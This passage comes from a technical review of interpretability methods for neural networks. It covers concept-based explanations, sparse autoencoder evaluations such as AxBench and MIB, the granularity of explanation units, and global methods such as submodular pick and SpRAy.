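Saini and Papalexakis wanted a method with no segmentation tool and no example sets. They run $N$ images through the network and store the results in two groups of matrices. Each matrix $D_i$ holds one colour channel of the images, with a row for each pixel and a column for each image. Each matrix $A_j$ holds the activations of one layer, with a row for each neuron and the same columns. They then look for matrices $P_i$, $O_j$ and $F$, with no negative entries, that make this quantity small:

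$$J=\sum_i\lVert D_i-P_iF\rVert_F^2+\sum_j\lVert A_j-O_jF\rVert_F^2+\lambda_P\sum_i\lVert P_i\rVert^2+\lambda_O\sum_j\lVert O_j\rVert^2+\lambda_F\lVert F\rVert^2.$$

The first two sums measure how badly the products reproduce the pixels and the activations, and the $\lambda$ terms discourage large entries. The number of hidden factors, $d$, is much smaller than the number of pixels or neurons.

- $F$ has $d$ rows and $N$ columns. Each column gives one image's weight on every factor.
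- $P_i$ has a row for each pixel. Its columns show which pixels go with each factor.
- $O_j$ has a row for each neuron in layer $j$. Its columns show which neurons go with each factor.

If an image has a weight of 0.9 on factor 3, 0.2 on factor 2 and zero elsewhere, the factorisation approximates its activations in layer $j$ by 0.9 times one column of $O_j$ plus 0.2 times another. The factorisation is "coupled" because it uses the same $F$ for the pixels and for every layer. Because no entries are negative, factors cannot cancel each other, which makes it easier to read an image as a sum of parts. This also limits the method to layers with non-negative activations, such as those that follow a ReLU.

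To find the matrices, Saini and Papalexakis start from non-negative values and repeatedly multiply each entry by a ratio. For the neurons, the update is

$$O_j\leftarrow O_j*\frac{A_jF^{T}}{O_jFF^{T}+\lambda_O O_j},$$

where the multiplication and division work entry by entry. An entry grows when the current product falls short of the data and shrinks when it overshoots, and it can't turn negative.

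They tested the method on a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, trained to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-100 into 100 classes. For each of twenty factors, they added up the weights in $F$ by class and looked at the classes and images with the highest totals. Many of the groups make sense. For example, the top classes for one factor were willow, maple, pine and oak, and those for another were boy, woman, girl and baby.

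The names came from CIFAR-100's superclasses, which are broader groups of classes such as "trees" and "people". Saini and Papalexakis used these labels only to name the factors, after the factorisation, so their claim to need no labels holds for finding the factors. On an unlabelled collection, someone would have to name each factor by looking at its top images, as with ACE. Superclass names can also mislead readers who see only the name. The factor named "reptiles" has caterpillar, skunk and worm as its top classes, although its superclass total may come from several actual reptiles with middling weights.

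The columns of $O_j$ became less similar to each other in deeper layers, which suggests that the network uses increasingly separate groups of neurons for different kinds of object. A second network, VGG-11, showed a similar pattern.

The pixel results are harder to interpret. For a factor with mountains, castles and bridges, the strongest pixels were blue at the top, green in the middle and red at the bottom. This pattern could reflect what the network has learned, but it could just as well reflect what outdoor photographs look like, since $F$ has to reproduce the pixels as well as the activations. The objective doesn't include the class scores, so a factor can be prominent without affecting any prediction.

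TCAV could check for such an effect, but Saini and Papalexakis computed TCAV scores only for a different version of the model. That version left out the pixels, added a penalty that makes $F$ sparser, and analysed a ResNet-18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The interpretations of the twenty factors above are based on inspection. Saini and Papalexakis did not run a user study or a quantitative comparison with ACE, LIME or Network Dissection.

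### What a fixed list of concepts does to an explanation

Labelling takes time, and the labels also affect the explanation. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained the same network with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, and compared the results. The network classifies scenes into 365 types, such as bedroom or cornfield, and both datasets are parts of Broden.

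They began with a simple method of their own, a regression that predicts the network's output from the concepts people have labelled in each image. The top concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the labels came from ADE20k, but plaything and road when they came from Pascal.

Network Dissection did little better. Ramaswamy and colleagues used it to label 123 neurons with both ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 received very different labels. For instance, neuron 239 was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k (IoU 0.069) and a horse detector with Pascal (IoU 0.171), both above the method's cut-off of 0.04. They also found that the label from one dataset usually scored below the cut-off on the other, which suggests that most of these neurons were not responding to both things.

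To test TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each of two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 92 per cent on ADE20k and 88 per cent on Pascal. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50 per cent.) But the ADE20k and Pascal vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A network's measured sensitivity to "box" therefore depends heavily on which pictures of boxes the user collected. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets cause the mismatch. For example, dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images. They recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's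 training data, but acknowledge that few labelled datasets exist.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also object that the concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. If a network recognises a bathroom by its toilet, it presumably has to recognise toilets. They trained linear detectors for Broden's concepts on the features of a pretrained ResNet-18 and scored them by normalised average precision, which adjusts for some concepts being rarer than others. The median was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, higher than all five main concepts in its explanation, which ranged from toilet (39.9) down to screen door (9.6).

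This argument is weaker than the one about datasets. The scene classifier's whole network was trained to recognise scenes, while the concept detectors were linear models on top of features learned for another purpose. A class can also be easier to recognise than any one of its parts, because several unreliable cues together can identify a bathroom. So a low score for "screen door" is a reason to doubt an explanation that uses that concept, but it can't prove the explanation false.

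Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example images for each class. Participants who saw concepts marked which ones were present in a photograph. Their answers determined a score for each of four classes, and the highest-scoring class counted as their prediction of the network's output.

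| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Outputs predicted correctly | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | Not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Using more concepts took longer and led to more mistakes. Regardless of how many were used, concepts were barely more useful than examples. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations above 20 percentage points for every accuracy figure.

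The paper's recommended limit of 32 concepts comes mainly from a separate question about preferences. Participants saw how accurate explanations of different lengths were and chose the one they liked best. Only 6 per cent chose 64 concepts, and 82 per cent chose 8, 16 or 32. Nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts, so the study doesn't show how many would make it too hard. The limit is also a weak argument for doing without labels, since an SAE, which is trained without them, can have over a hundred thousand features, although only a few are active at once.

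### What a few labelled examples buy

If labels bias explanations, it would help to know what is lost without them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with methods that learn each concept from examples, using Gemma 2, a family of Google language models, and Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for it. For each layer tested, it took 500 concepts from descriptions that a language model had written for the SAEs' own features, which should have given the SAEs an advantage.

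The supervised methods had 144 training texts for each concept, half of which contained the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model wrote the negative ones, with no human labelling. Wu and colleagues give a price of less than \$0.00006 per example, so the training texts for one concept cost under a cent. The test set also included harder negatives, in which a related word appears in another sense.

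The simplest supervised method averages the activations over texts with the concept and subtracts the average over texts without it. The result is a direction, like a TCAV vector. A linear probe is even closer to TCAV because it is a classifier trained to separate the two sets.

Wu and colleagues also tested steering, in which they push the model's activations in the concept's direction as it writes, to make the concept appear in the text. Another language model gives the text three separate scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a text that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall.

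| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The two SAE rows use the same SAEs. In one, Wu and colleagues used the feature that the description belonged to. In the other, they used the training texts to pick the feature that detected the concept best, which closed about 90 per cent of the gap to the best method. So most of the SAEs' shortfall in detection came from matching features to descriptions. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic descriptions, which tend to be about particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

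The detection test is fairly easy, though. Counting words, without looking inside the model, did about as well as the better SAE result, because texts that a language model writes on request contain telltale words.

The benefit of labels also depends on the task. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples didn't improve steering, and the linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than the SAE. Prompting, or telling the model to include the concept, beat all of these methods at steering by a wide margin.

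### Human tags for SAE features

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs and that better labels would show this. Their labels come from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where people tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measure the share of a post's tokens on which it is active, and predict a tag when that share passes a threshold. They discard rare tags and features with little apparent influence on the model's output, then keep the fifty best matches between features and tags in a forum.

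Steering with these features in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model scored much higher than in AxBench. In several forums it came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that AxBench used as a baseline. It still scored below prompting. The features did almost as well when Jørgensen and Hansen left out the check on the features' influence, so matching tags alone was enough to find features that affect the text.

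This supports the idea that poor descriptions held SAEs back, but the comparison with LoRA is unreliable. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and didn't train it on the new tags. Prompting also improved with the tags, which they suggest may be easier for the model to understand, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen could also drop any tag without a good matching feature, whereas AxBench required an answer for every concept on its list.

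Their method also loses the SAE's main advantage in this comparison, which is that it needs no human labels. The SAE is still trained without them, but using it well took thousands of hand-tagged posts.

### Whether SAE features save labels

SAE features might reduce the number of labels a user has to supply, because a classifier that starts from meaningful features should have less to learn than one that starts from raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical.

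In one study, researchers found the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features whose average activation differed most between the two answers to each task, and trained a logistic regression on 16 or 128 of them. They compared this method with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations with the same labels. They then considered a practitioner who tries every available method on validation data and uses the best one. If SAEs are useful, adding them to the options should improve that practitioner's results on new data.

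With plenty of data, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) classifier scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better under difficult conditions, so they also tested them with as few as two training examples and with one answer much rarer than the other. SAEs produced no average gain in either case. In a direct comparison, SAEs also did no better than logistic regression on raw activations when some of the training labels were wrong.

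They were often worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature used to spot the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations. It did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced the small advantage for SAEs that an earlier experiment at Anthropic had found. Their SAE classifier, which used features from the whole text, outperformed ordinary classifiers that used only the last token on 19.6 per cent of the tasks they tried. When the ordinary classifiers could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent.

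They caution that even a perfect set of features might help only a little with classification. Both this study and AxBench test every method on concepts chosen in advance, so neither can measure how often an SAE reveals something nobody had thought to test. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods need the concept to be specified beforehand.

One of the two discoveries Kantamneni and colleagues describe is a feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences. Many of its apparent mistakes on a well-known grammar dataset turned out to be errors in the dataset's labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, possibly because it had less freedom to fit the wrong labels. But logistic regression had also pointed to bad labels.

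Kantamneni and colleagues made the other discovery in a task of telling human writing from ChatGPT's. A feature that did well responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They then ran the ordinary logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too responded most strongly to punctuation.

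## How fine-grained the insight is

Granularity is the size of the unit that an explanation scores. A saliency map scores pixels, a LIME weight scores a patch, and a TCAV score is for a concept. Granularity doesn't depend on how many inputs the explanation covers. A saliency map for one chest X-ray and an average of saliency maps over ten thousand X-rays both score pixels.

Swamy and colleagues use granularity in this sense in their property table, where they list LIME's as "feature" and TCAV's as "concept". The levels in Wang and colleagues' table are different, because an explanation could draw on every layer of the network and still be coarse in each one.

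### From pixels to layers

| Level | A question one can answer with it | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Where would a tiny change to the photograph affect the zebra score most? | Does the colour, the texture or the shape matter there? |
| Region | How far does the zebra probability fall when the flank is grey? | Which property of the flank made the difference? |
| Concept | Does more "striped" raise the zebra score? | Which part of this photograph counts as striped? |
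| Neuron | Which images make unit 200 most active? | Does the layer represent a concept that no single neuron tracks? |
| Direction | Which combination of neurons tracks stripes? | Is this the only sensible way to divide up the layer? |
| Layer | Can a classifier recover "striped" from these activations at all? | Which neurons or directions carry it? |

Pixels and regions are parts of the input, while neurons, directions and layers are parts of the network, so the rows don't form a single scale from small to large. Moving from regions to neurons answers a different question, and doesn't necessarily give a more detailed answer to the old one. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. Attribution methods mostly show where in the input the features that matter to the network are, and often fail to show what those features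 are.

Lee and colleagues note that a classifier trained on a layer's activations may pick up a correlation that the network doesn't use.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers mean by a "feature" inside a network: a neuron, a linear direction, an element of an SAE's dictionary, or a component of a circuit (a part of the network that carries out some task). It attributes these different uses to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) requires a good method to work at more than one level, interpreting both single neurons and groups of them.

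### Why the neuron is a doubtful unit

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, and one concept can also be spread over many neurons. A neuron may therefore not be the natural unit of explanation, even though it is the smallest part of the network with its own output.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the network has to represent stripes, grass and wheels. It could give each concept a direction:

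- stripes: $(1, 0)$
- grass: $(0, 1)$
- wheels: $(0.6, 0.8)$

Grass alone gives neuron 2 an activation of 1.0, and a wheel alone gives it 0.8. The images that most activate neuron 2 would therefore show lawns and bicycles, which have no obvious connection. Wheels have no neuron of their own, but the dot product of the activations with $(0.6, 0.8)$ can still detect them. A wheel scores $0.36 + 0.64 = 1.0$, grass scores 0.8 and stripes score 0.6, so a cut-off of 0.9 picks out the wheels.

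For a zebra standing in grass, the activations are $(1, 1)$, and the wheel detector returns 1.4, higher than for an actual wheel. Three concepts fit into two neurons only if they rarely occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this interference and polysemantic neurons as the drawbacks of superposition.

A concept can also be spread over several neurons without making them hard to read. An essay from Anthropic distinguishes superposition from composition, both of which people call "distributed". To represent four shapes in four colours, a network could use sixteen neurons, one for each combination, or eight, one for each colour and one for each shape. In the eight-neuron version, a red square involves two neurons, but each has one meaning and a person can read it separately. Neurons become hard to read when unrelated concepts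 share them, so showing that a concept involves many neurons isn't enough to show that they are hard to read.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in real networks. Lee and colleagues report that Fong and colleagues represented concepts better with weighted combinations of filters than with single filters. They also report that Mu and colleagues got higher IoU scores by labelling a filter with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", instead of one word. The gain from formulas is weaker evidence, because a search that allows both formulas and single words can't do worse than a search of single words alone, and will usually find a slightly better fit.

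Bau and colleagues, by contrast, found that a layer's neurons match more concepts than randomly rotated axes do. They took the last convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise places, and applied random rotations to its 256 channels. The number of concepts matched fell as the rotation grew. A rotation can be undone, so it loses no information, and the drop therefore suggests that interpretability depends on the particular axes and not only on the layer as a whole. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a later version of the work, reports a significant drop in both networks it tested.

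This shows that neurons are better than random directions, but not that they are better than directions found by deliberate search, which is the comparison that matters for SAEs and CRAFT.

### How SAE width sets the grain

The user of an SAE partly chooses the granularity by setting its width, which is the number of features in its dictionary. A wider SAE tends to find narrower features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a well-known case of feature splitting, in which a small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had separate features for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64.

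*Gemma Scope* (2024) presents the public SAEs that AxBench later used, including a set made for studying how fine-grained the features are. The set covers six widths, doubling from about 16,400 features to about 524,000, for the same layers of the same models. At a given level of sparsity, wider SAEs reconstruct the activations better. But *Gemma Scope* warns that they may use some of the extra capacity for common combinations of features that narrower SAEs already have, instead of for new features.

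In the two-neuron layer, if a dictionary has one feature for stripes and one for grass, the zebra in grass needs both at strength 1, so the coefficients add up to 2. If we add a feature for "stripes in grass", with direction $(0.71, 0.71)$, it can reproduce the activations alone with a coefficient of about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the sparsity penalty is lower, although the new feature represents no property that the dictionary didn't already cover.

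*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) analyses a similar toy case with two yes-or-no properties, A and B. The SAE can learn A and B, or it can learn three features that never occur together: A only, B only, and both. A preference for sparsity favours the three-feature version because it always has fewer features active at once. The paper instead proposes minimising the total description length, which depends on both the number of active features and the information needed to specify each one, which grows with the size of the dictionary. Some splits then no longer shorten the description. The paper still treats a split as desirable if it introduces a real conceptual distinction.

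*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) found excessive splitting in an actual language model. The model completed sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the attribute was the order of the names, which has only two values. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split this attribute into many features, even when they could have used those features for other attributes. The split features were more similar across SAEs than chance would predict, so randomness in training wasn't the only cause. The paper doesn't call this a failure, because the order of the names is how a person would describe the sentence and may not be part of the sparsest description of the activations.

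*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* argues that splitting isn't evidence that the network has only narrow concepts of base64 and no general one. Its theory implies that dictionary learning inevitably splits a hierarchy of concepts, so the split would appear whether or not the network has the general concept.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes two related errors. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a narrower feature activates instead. For example, the information that "short" begins with S may be encoded in a feature for that word. In the case the survey cites, removing one feature at "short" cut the model's margin for the correct letter by more than 6, while no other feature had an effect above 0.5. In hedging, which affects SAEs that are too narrow, one feature merges several concepts that tend to occur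 together. Widening the dictionary to avoid hedging may increase splitting and absorption.

The survey also looked at splits that researchers had interpreted as finer units of meaning, such as the variants of an apostrophe feature that Cunningham and colleagues reported. It found no study showing that the split features had distinct causal roles. Without such a test, we can't tell whether a finer dictionary describes finer parts of the network or just cuts the same part into more pieces.

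### Asking people to judge neurons and directions

Colin and colleagues tested whether directions are easier for people to understand than neurons. They took 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and paired each neuron with a direction from the same layer.

To find the direction, they ran CRAFT on the layer's activations for the 300 images that most activated the neuron. Of the ten directions this produced, they kept the one that was most often the strongest across those images. They also checked that the directions mattered to the classifier's output. In ResNet50, directions and neurons did not differ significantly in importance, and in VGG16 the directions were slightly more important.

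Each participant saw two sets of nine images on opposite sides of the screen. One set strongly activated the neuron or direction, and the other set contrasted with it. Participants had to choose which of two new images, shown between the sets, matched the strongly activating set. Guessing should give 50 per cent accuracy. Of the 481 people recruited, 392 completed the study successfully.

| Experiment | Network | Directions | Neurons |
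|---|---|---|---|
| I: contrasting images barely activate the unit | ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| II: contrasting images also match in subject | ResNet50 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| III: same as II | VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% |

Colin and colleagues ran experiment II to remove a shortcut they had noticed in experiment I. If all the contrasting images are monkeys, a participant can rule out the new image with a monkey in it without working out what the unit responds to. For experiment II, they chose contrasting images with the same ImageNet labels as the activating ones, or related labels where there weren't enough. The gap between directions and neurons grew from 4.7 points in experiment I to 8.9 in experiment II, so the shortcut probably didn't cause it. When they looked through the trials, though, the fix seemed to have only partly worked.

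People did better with directions from deeper layers. The correlation between depth and accuracy was 0.35 for ResNet50 and 0.38 for VGG16. The correlations for neurons were weaker and not significant after correction.

The choice of unit also changed which network looked more interpretable. With neurons the two were about equal, and with directions ResNet50 was ahead. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 has more superposition, and they measured how closely each direction $d$ follows a single neuron in a layer of $p$ neurons:

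$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d\rVert_1/\lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p}-1}.$$

Here $\lVert d\rVert_1$ is the sum of the entries' absolute values and $\lVert d\rVert_2$ is the Euclidean length. The score is 1 for a direction that lies along a single neuron and 0 for one spread evenly over all of them. In the two-neuron layer, "stripes" scores 1 and "wheels" scores about 0.03. The averages were 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, a small but statistically significant difference. With only two networks, superposition is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the result.

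The design favours directions a little. CRAFT selected one direction out of ten because it was prominent across the neuron's top images, while the neuron was used as it was. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold for a dictionary learned from a whole layer at once, because CRAFT learned a separate small dictionary for each neuron.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, casts doubt on the task itself. It repeated an earlier version of the two-image test, which did not control for subject matter, but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking. Those images give almost no information about the neuron, so participants should have dropped to 50 per cent. Instead they scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. ResNet-50 had looked more interpretable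 in the earlier work, with 83 per cent against 80 for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 comes out ahead when each network's baseline is subtracted from its score.

They replaced the test with two others that have no answer options to eliminate. Participants either clicked where they thought a feature was active in a new image, or described the feature in their own words. All the features came from SAEs, so the study can't be used to compare SAE features with neurons. The analysis covered six vision transformers and 377 participants. On a scale where 50 is chance, clicking scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a model trained without labels, to 86 for ViT-B/16, a supervised classifier. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 scored lowest on both clicking and agreement between descriptions.

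Models whose features are active in small areas of the image tended to score better. This is at most weak evidence for finer explanations, because it is a correlation across six models and a feature that covers a small area can still represent a broad concept such as "animal".

### Finding a variable inside a language model

People's judgements show whether a unit is recognisable. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a unit has the causal role a researcher assigns to it.

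Someone adding 17 + 25 on paper carries a one from the units column and gets 42. If the model does the same, some part of its activations should hold the carried one. To test a candidate part, the researchers run the model on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, and record that part's value. They then run 17 + 25 again with that value inserted. If the candidate holds the carried one, the model should answer 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps after which the model's output matches the prediction.

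The five methods divide the same layers in different ways. The simplest swaps the whole activation vector. Three others learn a mask that selects which units to swap, and the units are neurons in one method, SAE features in another and principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) in the third. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), starts with random perpendicular directions and adjusts them until the swaps have the predicted effect. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduces DAS and motivates it with a tiny network in which a search over neurons finds neither of two variables, but each variable lies exactly on one axis after a change of axes.

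The table shows three of the variables Mueller and colleagues tested, with the average over layers first and the best layer in brackets. Llama and Gemma are families of language models.

| What the method swaps | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question (Llama) | Carried one (Llama) | Continent of a city (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the variable (DAS) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (85) |
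| Selected neurons | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 66 (71) |
| Selected principal components | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 63 (70) |
| Selected SAE features | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| Whole vector | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 48 (62) |

DAS usually did best, and SAE features did no better than neurons. The whole vector was too coarse for most of these tests. In the best layer, it scored 100 for moving the answer itself, but it also moved everything else, so it couldn't separate the answer from its position.

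DAS's lead could come from its training as much as from its choice of unit, so it does not show that directions are better units than neurons. DAS uses knowledge of the variable to build its directions, whereas the other methods use that knowledge only to choose among units they already have. Principal components are also directions, and they did no better than neurons overall.

The result is also consistent with what Colin and colleagues found. Their participants judged neurons one at a time, whereas the mask in MIB can select any number of neurons. A group of neurons can hold a variable even if each neuron in it seems to respond to unrelated things, such as lawns and bicycles.

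Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs of the carried one in Llama and nothing above chance in Gemma. The models may not add this way, or the variable may not lie along a straight direction. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the second possibility. It reports on a competition that used the same benchmark, in which one team made significant gains at locating variables with low-dimensional and non-linear projections. Only that team entered this part of the competition, so the result is weak evidence for a general claim.

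### Scores that change with the grain

Comparing these methods requires scoring them at some granularity, and the choice affects the result. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) lists existing ways to score a unit's description, with the granularity of each. Network Dissection computes intersection over union across pixels, Bills and colleagues compute correlation across tokens, and a later method for vision models computes correlation across whole images.

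Suppose unit 200 is active in every image with stripes and in no others, but only at the centre of the striped area, so that it covers a quarter of the striped pixels. Its IoU for "striped" is 0.25 per pixel and 1.0 per image. Both numbers are correct, because per-pixel IoU measures how well the unit locates stripes, while per-image IoU measures how well it detects whether an image has any.

A coarse score can also hide an error. If every passage in a dataset contains both full stops and commas, the explanations "full stop" and "comma" score equally well per passage for a unit that is active only on full stops. Scoring per token distinguishes them, because the unit is inactive on commas.

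Finer units can score worse for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scores each SAE feature separately by its effect on the model's later computations. It shows that when a wide SAE splits one feature into two that add up to it, each gets only a fraction of the original score. If the split is even and the pass mark is 0.6, a feature that would have scored 1.0 becomes two that score 0.5 and both fail, although the dictionary still contains the same information.

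Mueller and colleagues faced the same difficulty with circuits, which can consist of whole components of a network or of single connections between them. To compare circuits of equal size, they had to define size. They counted a component as all its outgoing connections, and one neuron out of a thousand in a component as a thousandth of those connections. On the name-completion task in GPT-2, the better of two methods that select whole components missed the full model's behaviour by 0.27, compared with 0.03 for a closely related method that selects connections (0 is perfect, and random circuits scored 0.75). Mueller and colleagues think the coarser circuits did badly because each component counts as so many connections, which would mean that part of the finer circuits' advantage comes from how the benchmark measures size.

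## Summarising many inputs instead of explaining one

The scope of an explanation is the number of inputs it covers. Sokol and Flach call an explanation local if it covers one input or prediction, cohort if it covers a subgroup of the data or a region of the model's decision space, and global if it covers the whole model. An explanation of all the zebra photographs in a dataset would be a cohort explanation in this scheme, although Kim and colleagues call an explanation of a whole class global.

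An auditor usually needs more than local explanations, which each cover a single prediction. A classifier whose heat map highlights the lungs in one chest X-ray may still rely on a hospital's label in the next thousand. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise argues that heat maps for individual predictions can't show that a model consistently avoids "Clever Hans" behaviour, which means getting right answers from an accidental cue. The term comes from a horse called Clever Hans that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

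A linear model has one list of weights that holds for every input, but different features can matter to a neural network for different inputs, so a summary has to leave something out. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the example of a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average of the heat maps over all the ships highlights the centre of the image, which is of almost no use to an auditor.

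### Choosing a few explanations to read

Ribeiro and colleagues' submodular pick runs LIME on every input in a collection, then selects a few explanations for a person to read instead of averaging them. The user sets a budget $B$, the number of explanations they have time to read.

For a text classifier, the LIME weights form a matrix $W$ with a row for each document and a column for each word. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute value of word $j$'s weight in document $i$. Each word gets an importance $I_j$, and a set $V$ of documents gets a coverage $c(V)$:

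$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{some } i \in V \text{ has } W_{ij} > 0\bigr]\, I_j.$$

Coverage is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one selected explanation. Suppose there are four documents and, for simplicity, every weight is 0 or 1.

| | "posting" | "host" | "faith" | "church" | Coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.15 |
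| Document 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.56 |
| Document 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.15 |
| Document 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Importance | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 | |

With a budget of two, the procedure selects document 2 first. Document 2 already covers the words in documents 1 and 3, so the procedure selects document 4 next. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but this greedy procedure always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage.

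Ribeiro and colleagues compared submodular pick with random selection by asking people on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two text classifiers would work better on new data. Each condition had a hundred people, who each saw six documents. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that 75 per cent chose the better classifier when shown LIME explanations of random documents, and that submodular pick raised the share considerably.

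The method gives low importance to words that rarely appear in the explanations, so a small budget may leave out a rare word even if it is the cue an auditor most needs to see. Because it uses absolute values, the method also doesn't distinguish words that count for a class from words that count against it. And LIME has to explain every input before the selection can start. At the ten minutes per image that Ribeiro and colleagues reported for Inception, a thousand photographs would take about a week.

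Images raise a further difficulty because the twelfth patch of one photograph doesn't correspond to the twelfth patch of another, whereas a word like "host" is the same in every document. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by something like their colour histograms, but leave this to future work.

### Clustering heat maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues wanted to find the different strategies a classifier uses without reading thousands of heat maps. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), groups the heat maps by similarity:

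1. Compute a heat map for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels.
2. Shrink the heat maps to one small, uniform size.
3. Build a graph that links each heat map to the ones most like it, and divide the graph into clusters.
4. Use the graph's eigenvalues to judge how many clusters there are, and show them to a person.

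The eigenvalues help because the Laplacian, the matrix usually used, has exactly four eigenvalues of zero for a graph of four completely separate groups. If the groups are almost separate, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. This gap isn't always obvious in real data. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extends SpRAy to larger datasets, calls the number of clusters a critical decision.

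Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique, rather than a deep network. SpRAy found four clusters of heat maps for the horse pictures. The heat maps in one cluster highlighted the horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two clusters highlighted a source tag, a line of text naming the photograph's origin, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

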